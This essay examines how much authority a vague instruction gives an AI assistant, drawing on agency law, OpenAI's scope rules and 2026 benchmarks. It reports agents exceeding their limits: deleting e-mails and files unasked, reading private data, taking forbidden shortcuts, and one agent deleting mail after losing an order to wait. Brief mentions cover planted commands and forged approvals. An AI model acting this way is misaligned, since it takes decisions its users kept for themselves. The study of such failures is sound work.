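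Some users give unhelpful replies. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested this with a simulated user who, a fifth of the time, gave one of four dismissive replies, such as "Just go with your best guess." REVOIR's model of the user didn't include such replies, but its answers were still the best or close to it. In a home, "whatever you think" can be a good answer about dinner, but it is a poor reason to give away a bag of clothes, because a user who isn't paying attention hasn't told the assistant what the bag is for.

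### Between asking and acting

Much of the burden of a question comes from the interruption, so it helps to ask several at once. Suppose that 1.5 of the 2 points are for getting Ruth's attention and 0.5 is for the question itself. Six separate questions add up to 12 points, while six in one conversation add up to 4.5. Once she is listening, an extra question about the bag adds only 0.5, so it is worth asking at any probability between 0.05 and 0.975. The assistant can therefore save minor uncertainties for a quiet moment after dinner, as long as the delay does no harm. It should still keep the list short, because Ruth will stop listening if it grows to thirty questions.

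Questions asked in advance also miss what comes up during the work. The assistant may learn that Ruth wants oat milk and then find that there is none. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 participants preferred checkpoints in the middle of a task to a single confirmation at the end. For a dinner party, that might mean checking the menu before shopping and again if the shop has no fish.

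The assistant can also propose a plan: "I'll hang up the washing, leave the bag where it is and start dinner at half past six. Would you change anything?" This shows Ruth assumptions that the assistant might not have thought to ask about. For example, half past six could be during Ben's swimming lesson, which she would notice at once. Users of Claude Code seem to take plans more seriously than permission prompts. Hyrax reports that they reject 39 per cent of plans and 3 per cent of permission prompts, though some of that difference may be because plans contain more to object to. Like a yes-or-no question, a plan also encourages the user to agree, so the assistant should put the doubtful items first and label them as doubtful.

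Horvitz's other suggestion is to do less when unsure. If LookOut couldn't tell which day a message meant, it opened the calendar at the right week and let the user choose. The assistant could similarly put the bag in the boot of the car, so that whoever next drives into town can drop it off. Say this is worth 6 if the clothes are for charity and −1 if they aren't, because somebody then has to look for them. Its expected value is 7p − 1, which beats waiting above a probability of 0.14 and beats asking below 0.33. At 27 per cent, after the look at the jacket, the boot is slightly better than a question. (Keeping acts easy to undo helps here and is a design aim in its own right.)

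This assumes that the assistant asks someone who is entitled to answer. If the clothes are Daniel's, Ruth may know that he meant to mend the jacket, or she may hate it and readily tell the assistant to give it to charity.

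## What a vague instruction authorizes

If the jacket is Daniel's, Ruth's yes isn't enough to let the assistant give it away. Correctly guessing that she would say yes gives the assistant even less authority, no matter how certain it is that she wants the jacket gone.

Expected-value calculations like the one for the bag have no place for permission, because they rank every act the assistant is able to take. Permission belongs one step earlier, in deciding which acts to rank. Write S for the scope of authority, which is the set of acts the user has permitted, by words or by implication. The assistant should then take

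the act a in S with the highest Σ P(θ | e) · U(a, θ).

Better predictions improve the ranking but add nothing to S. If a designer instead ranked every act and subtracted a penalty for overstepping, Ruth's curiosity could outweigh Daniel's privacy. With a penalty of 50, for example, the assistant would open Daniel's hospital letter whenever it expected the news to be worth more than 50 to Ruth.

### Deleting the right e-mails

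The distinction is harder to defend when the agent guesses right than when a wrong guess does damage. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical user, Emily, who asks her agent to look through her work inbox and suggest which messages she could archive or delete. The agent gives her a list, but it has already archived several threads and deleted a handful of messages. Emily checks at once and finds that the archived threads were unimportant and the deleted messages were promotions, so she has lost nothing she wanted.

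Zhang, Li and colleagues hold that the agent did something wrong whatever the outcome. They give three reasons, which are Emily's control, her trust, and her accountability for what the agent does in her name. Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. Emily asked for suggestions, so she kept the decision about each message for herself.
2. Making a decision that someone has kept for herself wrongs her, even if she would have decided the same way.
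3. The agent made that decision when it deleted the messages.
4. So the agent wronged Emily, although she would have deleted the same messages.

Most of the disagreement is about the second premise, and the three reasons don't support it equally well. Emily's trust suffers only if she finds out what the agent did. She can then no longer assume that a request for suggestions will produce only suggestions, and she may have to check her mailbox every time. Accountability matters because her employer may blame her if the agent deletes something the firm had to keep, but an agent that never made mistakes wouldn't expose her to that risk.

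Control is the only reason that still applies if the agent is always right and Emily never finds out. The philosopher Arthur Ripstein describes a stranger who lets himself into an empty house and naps in the owner's bed, on linen he brought himself. He damages nothing and the owner never knows. Most people still think he had no right to be there, because the owner decides who sleeps in her bed. An inbox is less intimate than a bed, but Emily has the same right to decide what stays in it.

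Someone who thinks the agent did nothing wrong can start from what control is for:

1. Emily's control over her inbox matters because it lets her have the inbox she wants.
2. The deletions gave her the inbox she wants.
3. When she finds out, she approves.
4. So she has nothing left to complain about.

Lawyers call this kind of approval ratification. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars that publishes summaries of American law, defines it as "the affirmance of a prior act done by another". The act then has the same effect as if an agent with authority had done it.

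Ratification supports this argument less than it seems to. If the agent had been allowed to delete the messages, Emily would have nothing to ratify. She is also free to refuse, even for a bad reason, so the agent can't count on her approval in advance. And she might be pleased with these deletions without wanting the agent to delete anything else.

The agent also has to act before it knows whether Emily will approve. Suppose it judges each message correctly 98 per cent of the time, its mistakes are independent, and it deletes 40 messages. The chance that she would have deleted all 40 is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45 per cent. In practice, then, a rule that permits whatever she later approves lets the agent act on its own prediction of what she will like.

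Emily may reasonably decide afterwards that the matter isn't worth a complaint. If she tells the agent to keep deleting promotions, it has her permission from then on. But the first argument is a better rule for the agent, because the agent can apply it without knowing how things will turn out.

### What the law allows a human agent to do

Agency law, which covers people who act for others, has the most developed rules about vague instructions. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines agency as the relationship that arises when a principal shows that she agrees to an agent acting on her behalf and under her control, and the agent agrees to do so.

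An agent has actual authority for an act if he reasonably believes, based on what the principal has communicated to him, that "the principal wishes the agent so to act". Emily's agent had good reason to believe that she wanted the promotions gone, but it lacked authority to remove them because she had said nothing to suggest that she wanted the agent to do so.

Open Casebook's *Actual Authority* tells law students to check whether the agent's belief was reasonable and whether it was based on the principal's words or actions towards the agent. An assistant that has watched Ruth for a year could easily pass the first test and fail the second, because her habits may show what she likes but aren't meant as messages to the assistant.

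Authority also covers acts that the principal never mentions. Open Casebook gives the example of a car owner who asks someone to repair her brakes. She doesn't have to authorize him to use a half-inch socket or tell him which way to turn it, but her request doesn't allow him to open a research laboratory to develop new braking technology. Under the Restatement, an agent may do what the instruction implies, along with whatever is "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", as the agent reasonably understands them.

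Incidental acts can matter more than the principal expects. In a case covered by the American Law Institute's *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (2018), homeowners hired roofers, who ordered and opened packages of shingles with contract terms displayed on them. The court held that the homeowners were bound by those terms, even though they hadn't agreed to them themselves. An assistant that orders groceries will also have to accept a shop's terms of sale, which Ruth may never read.

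Brake repair has a narrow objective, so it is fairly clear which acts are incidental to it. Ruth wants somebody to take care of what the family needs, and almost any useful act could count as incidental to that, so the word "reasonably" has to set most of the limits. A sensible new housekeeper given the same instruction would buy milk, but she wouldn't replace the freezer just because its door doesn't close properly.

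A prediction about the principal's wishes can end an agent's authority but can't create it. Under the Restatement, authority ends when circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer agree to the act. If the assistant learns that Ruth has lost her job, it should ask before it sends the usual wine order. But learning that she has had a pay rise wouldn't authorize it to start ordering better wine.

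The agent must also act only within his actual authority and follow the principal's lawful instructions. A duty of loyalty forbids him to take a material benefit from a third party through his position, or to use the principal's confidential information for somebody else's purposes. The principal can consent to exceptions, but only if the agent tells her the relevant facts and she consents to a specific act or a specified type of act. By that standard, "take care of what we need" would not cover ordering from a shop because it pays the assistant's maker a commission.

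### Help that nobody asked for

Agency begins with somebody's consent, so it offers little guidance about people who haven't given any, such as the guest. Many European legal systems have a separate doctrine for acting on someone's behalf without their consent, inherited from Roman law and called *negotiorum gestio* (the management of another's affairs). It covers, for example, a neighbour who has a burst pipe repaired while the owners are on holiday. English and American courts are more likely to treat such a helper as a meddler who can't claim his costs.

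Under the German Civil Code's version of the doctrine, the helper must act in the owner's interest and take account of the owner's actual or presumed wishes. He must tell the owner as soon as he can and, unless waiting would be dangerous, leave the decision to the owner. If he does all this properly, he can recover his expenses. If he should have realised that the owner didn't want his help, he has to pay for any resulting damage, however careful he was. Someone who steps in to avert an imminent danger is liable only for intent or gross negligence.

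The Roman jurist Ulpian judged unrequested help by whether it was useful when it began, so a man who propped up a neighbour's building could claim the cost even if it later burned down. But Ulpian also reported an objection to applying this too broadly. The owner might have abandoned the building because he couldn't afford to maintain it, and then he shouldn't have to pay somebody for saving it. Whether help is justified therefore depends on whether it was sensible and wanted at the time, not on how it turned out.

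The doctrine relies on presumed wishes, which are a prediction, mainly because the owner can't be asked. It is therefore compatible with the distinction between prediction and permission. If a pipe bursts while the family is out, the assistant should turn off the water, even if its only instruction was to set the table. Daniel's letter is different because he is usually in the next room, so the assistant can tell him about it. If he were unconscious and an ambulance crew urgently needed to know what the hospital had prescribed, opening the letter would be much easier to defend.

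### Where the comparison with a human agent fails

An AI assistant isn't an agent in the legal sense. The Restatement defines agency as a relationship between persons, and its official comments treat a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. So when the assistant oversteps, any legal responsibility lies with a person or a company.

The legal scholar Noam Kolt examines the comparison in *Governing AI Agents* (2025). He finds that AI agents raise familiar problems because they may have information their users lack, they exercise discretion, and users can't be sure of their loyalty. But he argues that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement may not work on systems that make decisions nobody can interpret and operate at great speed and scale.

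A housekeeper knows she may lose her job for reading other people's post. Ruth can replace the assistant, but she can't assume that the prospect of being replaced will deter it. A housekeeper also opens letters one at a time, so Daniel might catch her opening the first one, whereas a software agent with the same misunderstanding could read ten years of his e-mail in a morning.

These differences make agency law a poor guide to how an assistant will behave and how to correct it. They matter less for what the assistant ought to do, because Ruth's sentence means roughly the same whether she says it to a machine or a housekeeper. If anything, they are a reason for the machine to interpret it more narrowly until the family has another way to control the machine.

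### Three kinds of scope

The same request can have several different limits, depending on who sets them. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *OVERACT*, study agents that retrieve more private data than a request requires. If a customer asks a banking agent to check her balance, one look-up is enough, but the agent may also retrieve her past transactions, savings and card details. The paper distinguishes three scopes:

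- **Benchmark-authorized scope** is the set of tools that the user's literal words call for.
- **User-preferred scope** is what this particular user would actually want.
- **Deployment-safe scope** is what a company's policy or the applicable rules permit.

The first can be calculated as the smallest set of tools sufficient for the request. If two sets are equally small, it is the one that exposes fewer kinds of personal information. Any other tool the agent uses is excess. Zhang, Wan and colleagues chose this strict definition to score agents consistently, and they don't claim that users would object to every excess look-up. The customer, for example, might be glad to see a suspicious payment next to her balance.

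Ruth's open mandate doesn't fix the first scope. In *OverAct*, even the vague requests have an exact answer, because each rewords a precise request and has the same minimal set of tools. Ruth's instruction has no precise version behind it, so nobody can find the smallest set of acts that meets a family's needs without first deciding what those needs are.

Her instruction doesn't set the third scope either, since she can't change the law, the manufacturer's policy or Daniel's rights by talking to the assistant. It comes closest to the second, because she is asking the assistant to go by the family's needs instead of a list. But she hasn't permitted everything she would like. Agency law points to a scope between her literal words and her wishes, which covers whatever a reasonable helper would take her to have permitted.

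| Act | Would Ruth like it? | Do outside rules and other people's rights allow it? | Has she permitted it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering the usual milk | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Buying a $600 freezer | Perhaps | Yes | No, though the assistant may compare prices |
| Moving the guest's coat to a hook | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Looking through its pockets | Perhaps | No | No |
| Opening Daniel's letter | Perhaps | No | No, and she can't |

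Buying milk is an easy case because the family buys it regularly, it costs little, and Ruth has given the assistant access to the shopping account, presumably so that it can shop. But being able to do something doesn't mean being allowed to, as Zhang, Li and colleagues point out about deleting somebody's files. With access to the family's calendar, for instance, the assistant could cancel Ben's swimming lessons without having permission to.

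Larger purchases need clearer permission, but Ruth can extend the assistant's permission without saying so. If she looks through the shopping bill each week and doesn't object when the assistant adds washing powder, it can reasonably conclude that she doesn't mind. Her silence is much weaker evidence if the charge was in a bank statement she never opened. Ben, who is six, can't extend the permission at all. Under the Restatement, a person can appoint an agent for an act only if he has the legal capacity to do it himself, so Ben can't have the assistant buy him a drone that he couldn't buy in a shop.

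The guest who left his coat over a chair in Ruth's hall hasn't agreed to anything, but guests generally expect their host to move a coat that is in the way, and Ruth can hand that job to the assistant. Guests don't expect anyone to wash the coat, let alone look through its pockets. The assistant can tidy the hall as Ruth wants without learning anything about the guest.

The objection to reading Daniel's letter is more basic. Ruth can only pass on permissions that she has. She may ask the assistant to bring in the post, sort it and put Daniel's letters on his desk, but she can't give it permission to read them. Daniel now gives the assistant instructions too, so he could allow it himself, but his request for cake doesn't do that, however broadly the assistant interprets it.

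### OpenAI's rules on scope

AI companies have begun to write such rules for their own systems. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its guide to how its models should behave, requires a "clear, mutually understood scope of autonomy" between user and assistant. This scope defines which smaller goals the assistant may pursue, how much money, time and data it may use, and when it must stop to ask. It can come from the product's design or from a conversation.

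In one of the document's examples, a user asks the assistant to plan a business trip to London and book everything through his saved travel account. The assistant first sends back its understanding of the job, including the dates, the hotel area, a total budget of $4,000 and a 24-hour limit for making the bookings. It then asks whether to go ahead.

OpenAI requires the assistant to keep to the agreed scope, even when it thinks the user would benefit from an act outside it. If a wider scope would give much better results, the assistant must ask for one. Every scope also needs a time limit, after which the assistant stops until the user confirms a new one.

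Even when an action is within scope, the assistant must keep its side effects small for the user and for other people. If a user asks it to delete old promotional e-mails, the response OpenAI approves is to offer to archive them so that he can get them back. OpenAI therefore expects an assistant that has permission to delete to be more cautious than Emily's agent, which didn't have permission.

The document is less clear about what a vague instruction permits. One passage forbids the assistant to pursue goals in ways that aren't "directly stated or logically dictated by the instructions". For instance, an assistant may advise a user on a quarrel with a colleague but may never message the colleague on its own. Strictly applied, that passage could rule out the milk, which Ruth's sentence neither mentions nor logically requires. But the document also tells the assistant to consider implicit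 goals and to assume that users want roughly what a reasonable person would want, to avoid asking trivial questions. OpenAI added the scope rules in September 2025, and its *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe them as allowing "explicit or implicit agreement" and compare the assistant to a consultant with an agreed scope of work. Read that way, the rules are close to the law on implied authority.

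The London example is the most useful part for Ruth. On Monday the assistant could reply that it will look after the washing and reorder groceries the family has bought before, for up to $80 a week. It could add that it won't open anybody's post, will ask before anything leaves the house, and will check with her again on Sunday. This takes her a minute, and she can still leave the noticing and planning to the assistant. But she would have to renew the arrangement regularly, which is a nuisance for someone who wanted to stop thinking about it.

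The burst pipe is a harder case for these rules. German law would favor a bystander turning off the water, while an assistant whose scope is limited to the dinner table would have to ask first, even if nobody could answer. OpenAI's strictness is understandable, because an assistant allowed to leave its scope in an emergency might also see emergencies where there are none. The simplest solution is to include a few emergency actions in the scope from the start, such as turning off water or calling the fire brigade.

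The rules quoted here date from October 2025. OpenAI last updated the document in August 2026, and the release notes mention no change to them. The rules describe how OpenAI wants its models to behave, and *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) stresses that the company doesn't claim the models already do so perfectly.

### When Ruth and Daniel disagree

Ruth tells the assistant to keep the heating at 19 degrees, and an hour later Daniel asks for 22. Under the Model Spec, a later instruction replaces an earlier one from the same level of authority. That works well when one person changes her mind, but it also lets whichever partner spoke last overrule the other, so Ruth and Daniel could keep changing the setting all evening.

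Under agency law, two people can appoint the same agent for the same matter as coprincipals. An agent must follow his principal's lawful instructions, but the Restatement has no rule for which coprincipal to follow when their instructions conflict. It does require an agent who acts for both sides in a dealing between his principals to deal fairly and in good faith with each, tell each that he is also acting for the other, and disclose the facts that would affect their decisions. That is a good standard for a household assistant too. If it turns the heating down for Ruth, it should tell Daniel rather than let him think the boiler is broken.

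Many disagreements are easier to resolve once the assistant considers whose decision it is. Daniel decides about his jacket and letter, and Ruth about her clothes. Sometimes the assistant can satisfy both of them, for example by buying both oat milk and cow's milk. For a shared matter such as the heating, it can keep to the last setting they agreed on and tell them both that they want different things.

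If an act is hard to undo, one person's objection should outweigh the other's approval, so a bag containing both Ruth's and Daniel's clothes stays by the door until they agree. This rule favours whoever likes things as they are. Daniel could keep his papers on the dining table for months by objecting whenever Ruth asks the assistant to clear them away. The assistant can tell her that he objects, but they will have to settle it themselves.

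## How often present assistants overstep, and under what conditions

If the assistant agrees on Monday not to open anybody's post, whether Ruth can still rely on that on Thursday depends on how AI systems behave in practice. Four large tests of this appeared in 2026. All four used software agents working with simulated accounts and files, so their results apply more to an assistant that has Ruth's passwords than to a physical robot.

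### Forty-four cases and 286 tasks

AuthorizationBench covers the widest range of situations. Zhang, Li and colleagues, who invented the example of Emily and her over-tidied inbox, collected 44 documented cases of agents going beyond their instructions from forums, news reports, legal documents and research papers. For each case they recorded the user's instruction, what would count as finishing the job, and which acts lay outside the instruction. In one case, a user wants help with a programming error and lets the agent consult a forum. The agent may read the forum, but it oversteps if it posts there from her account, even if it then gives her the right fix.

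The researchers then made 242 more tasks by changing the setting, the stakes or the pressure on the agent. Every task contains at least one of 14 kinds of pressure. For example, an instruction may leave out where to stop, an expired order may still look valid, or the permitted route may take more steps than a forbidden shortcut. Two of the kinds are malicious, such as a command planted in a document or a forged approval.

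The simulation didn't block the forbidden acts, and an agent could always finish its task without them. A language model played the user and replied only when the agent contacted it. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, read the logs and decided whether the agent had overstepped. A human annotator who checked 100 logs agreed with 97 of its decisions.

### One run in five

Zhang, Li and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, each at low and high reasoning effort in three harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its memory). Agents overstepped in 19.2 per cent of the 6,864 runs across these 24 configurations. GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort in OpenAI's harness overstepped least, in 10.5 per cent of its runs, and GLM 5.3 at the same effort in the same harness overstepped most, in 26.6 per cent.

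Agents sometimes overstepped even when they completed the task. They completed 92 per cent of the runs and overstepped in 19.1 per cent of the completed runs. They also overstepped in 106 runs that they did not finish. For example, Gemini 3.8 Flash was asked to find a quarterly target in its workspace. It searched folders elsewhere on the computer, read a private finance file there, and ran out of steps before it had answered.

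Zhang, Li and colleagues conclude that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overstep in one of them. This holds only if the user's tasks resemble those in the study, each of which contains a pressure that the researchers added to test the agent. Most of Ruth's requests for milk would contain no such pressure. But the judge looked only for the acts listed for each task, so the study did not count overstepping that the researchers had not foreseen.

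Repeated runs show that the failures are concentrated in certain combinations of agent and task. The researchers ran 30 of the tasks three times in every configuration, which gave 720 combinations. The agent overstepped at least once in 24.3 per cent of them. If every run had carried an independent 19.2 per cent risk, the figure would have been about 47 per cent. An agent that oversteps in one situation therefore tends to do it again in the same situation, so if Ruth's assistant reads one sealed letter, it is likely to read the next.

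More reasoning made almost no difference to the overall rate of overstepping, which was 19.3 per cent at low effort and 19.1 per cent at high effort. But GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 17.0 to 13.9 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 16.2 to 19.6 per cent. More reasoning can help an agent notice a limit, but it can also help it find reasons to take another step.

The potential for direct harm made little difference to how often agents overstepped. In 91 pairs of tasks, the forbidden act did direct harm in one version, such as losing money or exposing private data, but not in the other. Agents overstepped in 17.9 per cent of the harmful versions and 20.8 per cent of the harmless ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Only Gemini overstepped clearly less often in the harmful versions. Across the whole benchmark, more than a third of the oversteps did no direct harm, so a test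 that checked only for damage would have missed them.

### Ordinary pressure and hostile commands

Another 87 pairs of tasks differed only in where the pressure came from. Agents overstepped in 23.5 per cent of runs under ordinary pressure and in 17.6 per cent when the pressure was malicious. All four models and all three harnesses overstepped more under ordinary pressure, although the difference wasn't statistically clear for GLM 5.3 or for OpenAI's harness.

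One likely reason is that developers train models to distrust commands planted in documents, but a friendly colleague who suggests going a little further doesn't look like an attack. The guest's coat wouldn't look like one either if it were stained and hanging next to a pile of washing. The assistant has good reason to be handling clothes, so cleaning one more would seem helpful.

Hostile text is still a risk, since 17.6 per cent is a high rate. The malicious tasks also contained only planted text and forgeries, while a determined human attacker could adapt to the agent's replies. For a family that nobody is targeting, though, the results on everyday pressures are more relevant.

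### Agents that asked first

Agents consulted the simulated user before finishing in 31.8 per cent of the runs. They overstepped in 14.0 per cent of those runs and 21.6 per cent of the others. After adjustment for model, harness, reasoning effort and subject area, the odds of overstepping were about 40 per cent lower in runs where the agent consulted the user.

The experiment can't establish that asking keeps agents from overstepping, because the agents decided for themselves when to ask. If a task made its limits easy to see, an agent could both think of asking and stay within them, and the adjustment didn't rule this out because it didn't compare runs of the same task. Gemini 3.8 Flash may be an example. It asked in only 143 of its 1,716 runs and overstepped in three of those 143. Its questions may have worked very well, or it may have asked only where the problem was already obvious.

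The timing of the agents' questions also fits poorly with the simple explanation. Agents asked at least one question in 313 of the runs in which they overstepped. In 214 of those runs, they asked only after the first forbidden act, when it was too late to prevent it.

Comparing runs in which the agent asked a question before any overstep with all other runs is biased in favour of asking. The published counts give overstep rates of 4.9 per cent for the first group and 25.2 per cent for the second, but an agent that oversteps on its first move has no chance to ask beforehand, so its run is always counted in the second group. A fair test would use the same agent and tasks, and choose at random which runs must include a question before the risky step.

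The simulated user was also unusually good at stopping forbidden acts, because it had a list of them and instructions to refuse any that the agent proposed. It was always available and never got tired or changed its mind. Real users of coding agents caught fewer than one in seven dangerous commands in the data that Hyrax relayed, so asking Ruth could be much less effective than asking the simulated user.

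The runs were also short, capped at five minutes and 35 turns, whereas a mandate like Ruth's lasts for weeks. In that time the assistant could forget an early limit, or gradually start treating permission for one week's shopping as permission for every week's. These tests can't measure how often either happens.

### What vague wording does

The clearest evidence on vague requests comes from *OverAct* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues), which compared the number of tools an agent used with the minimum that the request's wording required. It tested seven models as agents with access to banking, healthcare, smart-home and five other kinds of data, using 240 requests, each written in a precise, a moderate and a vague version. On average, the agents used close to the minimum for precise requests and 2.7 times the minimum for vague ones.

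The researchers explain this with a threshold like the ones for acting and asking. If missing a needed look-up is nine times as bad as making an unneeded one, the agent should make every look-up with a probability above 0.1 of being needed. For example, suppose a health assistant has six data sources, with invented probabilities. For "When is my next appointment?" the calendar has a probability of 0.98 and every other source is below 0.05, so the assistant checks one source. For "How am I doing?" the six might have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.05, so it checks five. The assistant's attitude to privacy is the same in both cases, but more sources exceed the threshold when the request is vague.

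Zhang, Wan and colleagues present this as an interpretation and don't claim to have found such a calculation inside the models, but several results fit it. Changing the randomness of the models' output had no clear effect, so the extra look-ups weren't just accidents of sampling. Different models also tended to make the same extra look-ups, usually ones closely related to the request. As the number of available tools grew from 4 to 24, the extra look-ups increased and then levelled off, presumably because most of the added tools were irrelevant to the question.

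Smart-home data had the worst result of the eight areas, averaging 2.37 times the minimum across all three wordings. When asked "What's happening at home?", one agent used five tools. The researchers describe a version that kept only the camera feed as a success, because one tool was enough. That judgment depends heavily on how the benchmark counts. A family might well prefer an assistant that read the list of connected devices and the heating schedule to one that looked only through the camera.

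As a check, human annotators judged 340 of the extra look-ups as if they had made the requests themselves. They found 71 per cent unwanted, 17 per cent neutral and 12 per cent welcome. The unwanted share was 93 per cent for precise requests but 64 per cent for vague ones, where almost 16 per cent were welcome. A strict count therefore somewhat overstates the problem for vague requests, where guessing what else the user needs is part of the help. Even for these requests, though, annotators rejected the extra look-ups about four times as often as they welcomed them.

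Misunderstanding the request can't be the whole cause of excess look-ups. When Zhang, Wan and colleagues told agents to state in a sentence what the user was asking for before acting, the excess stayed about the same. Requiring agents to justify each planned look-up made it slightly worse, as if they took any reason to look as permission. The excess fell only when agents also had to remove unjustified look-ups from the plan, and then they sometimes removed a needed one.

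### Stated limits, and the product around the model

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests, among other things, whether coding assistants obey a user who tells them what is off limits. Its opening example is a request to tidy a folder with five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the user's project, and the fifth is an old backup with the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Three of the four coding products tested destroyed the backup. One of them, Anthropic's Claude Code, deleted all five files when running Claude Sonnet 4.6.

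The full benchmark has 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs. An act counts as overstepping if it falls outside what the user authorized and either changes something or reads from a sensitive place, such as a store of passwords. The benchmark detects these acts by applying fixed rules to the logs. The researchers admitted a scenario only after checking that a scripted cautious agent would overstep fewer times in it than a scripted reckless one.

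One study tested Claude Code, running on three models, in 76 scenarios. For each scenario, it compared a request that stated what the user had consented to with an otherwise identical request that left this out.

| Model inside Claude Code | Overstepped, limits stated | Overstepped, limits left out |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

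Qu and colleagues saw this as a warning about their own method, because a benchmark that spells out the limits tests whether an agent can follow a list rather than whether it can infer what the user would allow. For a user it is encouraging, because a sentence on Monday about what the assistant can do with the post may prevent most of the trouble with it.

Stating the limits helped much less in the main set of 500, where the wording, the files and the temptations all varied at once. GLM-4.6's overstepping rate was 14.4 per cent when the request did not hint at the limits and 11.8 per cent when it stated them. The 76 paired scenarios were a hand-picked pilot, so the effect there is probably close to the largest that a stated limit can have.

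The choice of product made an even bigger difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1 per cent of runs in OpenHands, 5.4 per cent in Codex CLI, 10.4 per cent in Gemini CLI and 27.7 per cent in Claude Code. OpenHands also completed slightly more of the tasks than the others, so its low rate didn't come from doing less.

Qu and colleagues credit OpenHands' habit of stopping to ask whether to continue. That explanation is uncertain, because they had switched off the products' confirmation prompts for the test, including those in OpenHands. The figure for Claude Code therefore applies to use with its permission prompts turned off. The rules for flagging oversteps were also somewhat too strict. Two people reviewed 50 of the runs and upheld 19 of the 25 oversteps that the rules had flagged. All six false alarms involved one type of scenario.

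In AuthorizationBench, by contrast, the three harnesses differed by less than two points on average, possibly because Zhang, Li and colleagues gave all three the same task tools and the same way to reach the user. GPT-5.6 Sol still did noticeably worse in Anthropic's harness (18.9 per cent) than in OpenAI's (13.5 per cent). A family that compares household assistants only by model would miss part of what determines their behaviour.

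### Capable agents and tempting shortcuts

*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest rates of overstepping. Each of its 648 tasks can be completed by a laborious but permitted route, and each also offers a forbidden shortcut that looks useful. In the paper's example, an agent has to draft a follow-up e-mail and already has the contact record it needs, but it also reads private customer histories and searches a manager's mailbox to improve the draft.

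The agent can exceed its limits in four ways: reading data it shouldn't, using tools it shouldn't, widening the task, and carrying on after the task is over. Reading data it shouldn't was the most common for nearly every model. It tended to happen in the first half of a run, while widening the task and carrying on came later. An assistant planning Ben's birthday might similarly start by reading the other parents' messages and, once the party is planned, go on to book next year's.

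None of the 13 models combined a high success rate with a low rate of overstepping. The models that completed the most tasks overstepped in 43 to 61 per cent of their runs. Llama-4-Maverick overstepped in only 3 per cent, but it completed just 27 per cent of the tasks, and an agent that does less has fewer chances to overstep.

Agents can succeed without overstepping, as at least one run did on 86 per cent of the tasks that Cao and colleagues analysed. Greater ability also doesn't always make an agent less careful. The largest Qwen model completed about as many tasks as a much smaller one but overstepped in 43 per cent of its runs, compared with 61 per cent for the smaller one. In AuthorizationBench, completion and overstepping were unrelated across the 24 configurations, but most of those completed over 90 per cent of their tasks, so the test had no really weak agents to compare with the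 strong ones.

The rates are high partly because of how the tasks were selected. The researchers tried each task on two models and normally kept it only if at least two of eight trial runs took a forbidden shortcut. They call the result a stress test and warn against reading it as an estimate of ordinary behaviour. Some of the permitted routes may also not work as intended. A human auditor checked 20 of the tasks and found the route workable in 14.

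### Why the rates don't combine

| Study | What the agents did | What counted as overstepping | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Li and colleagues | 286 office and personal tasks | An act from the task's list of forbidden acts | 10.5–26.6% of runs |
| Qu and colleagues | 500 coding and file tasks | An unauthorized change, or a look in a sensitive place | 0.2–27.7% of runs |
| Zhang, Wan and colleagues | 720 requests for personal data | Any tool beyond the smallest sufficient set | 1.2–2.4 times the tools needed |
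| Cao and colleagues | 648 tasks with a tempting shortcut | A forbidden use of a tool from the task's list | 2.9–61% of runs |

An average of these results would be meaningless. *OverAct* reports a ratio of tools, while the others report shares of runs, and those three percentages have different denominators. Suppose an assistant gets 100 ordinary requests, ten of which contain a real temptation to overstep, and it oversteps in five of those ten. Its rate is 5 per cent if all the requests are counted, but 50 per cent if only the tempting ones are.

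The same act can also pass one test and fail another. Suppose Ruth asks when Ben's next swimming lesson is, and the assistant also reads Daniel's hospital appointments. *OverAct* would count two tools where one was enough. AuthorizationBench would record an overstep only if somebody had put Daniel's appointments on the list for that task. Qu and colleagues' rules would count it as an overstep only if the hospital's records were on their list of sensitive places, because reading harmless information doesn't count.

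The two studies also used different models. Qu and colleagues tested several that newer versions had replaced by October, while AuthorizationBench tested more recent ones. The difference between 27.7 per cent in one study and 19.2 per cent in the other therefore does not measure progress.

None of the four studies tested a household robot or any other machine that moves things in a room. The closest evidence is the smart-home data in *OverAct* and the 25 tasks from personal life in AuthorizationBench. A robot might overstep less, because it works slowly and a person can see it pick up a bag. It might also overstep more, because a home has no list of tools to count and picking up the wrong coat produces no error message. The tests do support the conclusions that overstepping is common enough to plan for, that vague requests lead to more of it, and that its frequency depends on the product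 as well as the model.

### Misread wishes, lost instructions and botched work

The benchmarks mostly record that an agent overstepped, not why. Recorded incidents help identify the cause, especially when the user's exact request is known. In several, the agent misjudged what the user wanted, lost track of what she had said, or mishandled a task it had understood.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, had an experience much like Emily's. She told an agent to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she said so. It began deleting messages anyway. Her inbox was so large that the software had to condense its record of the conversation to make room, a step called context compaction, and it lost the order to wait. Yue had also tried to remove lines in the agent's standing instructions that told it to be proactive.

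Her request was clear, but the agent no longer had its wording, so better interpretation of vague instructions wouldn't have helped. One of the 14 pressures in AuthorizationBench reproduces this situation by adding so much ordinary material that an early limit drops out of view. A household assistant would face this constantly. By Thursday, Monday's promise about the post would be buried under four days of shopping lists, camera images and calendar entries.

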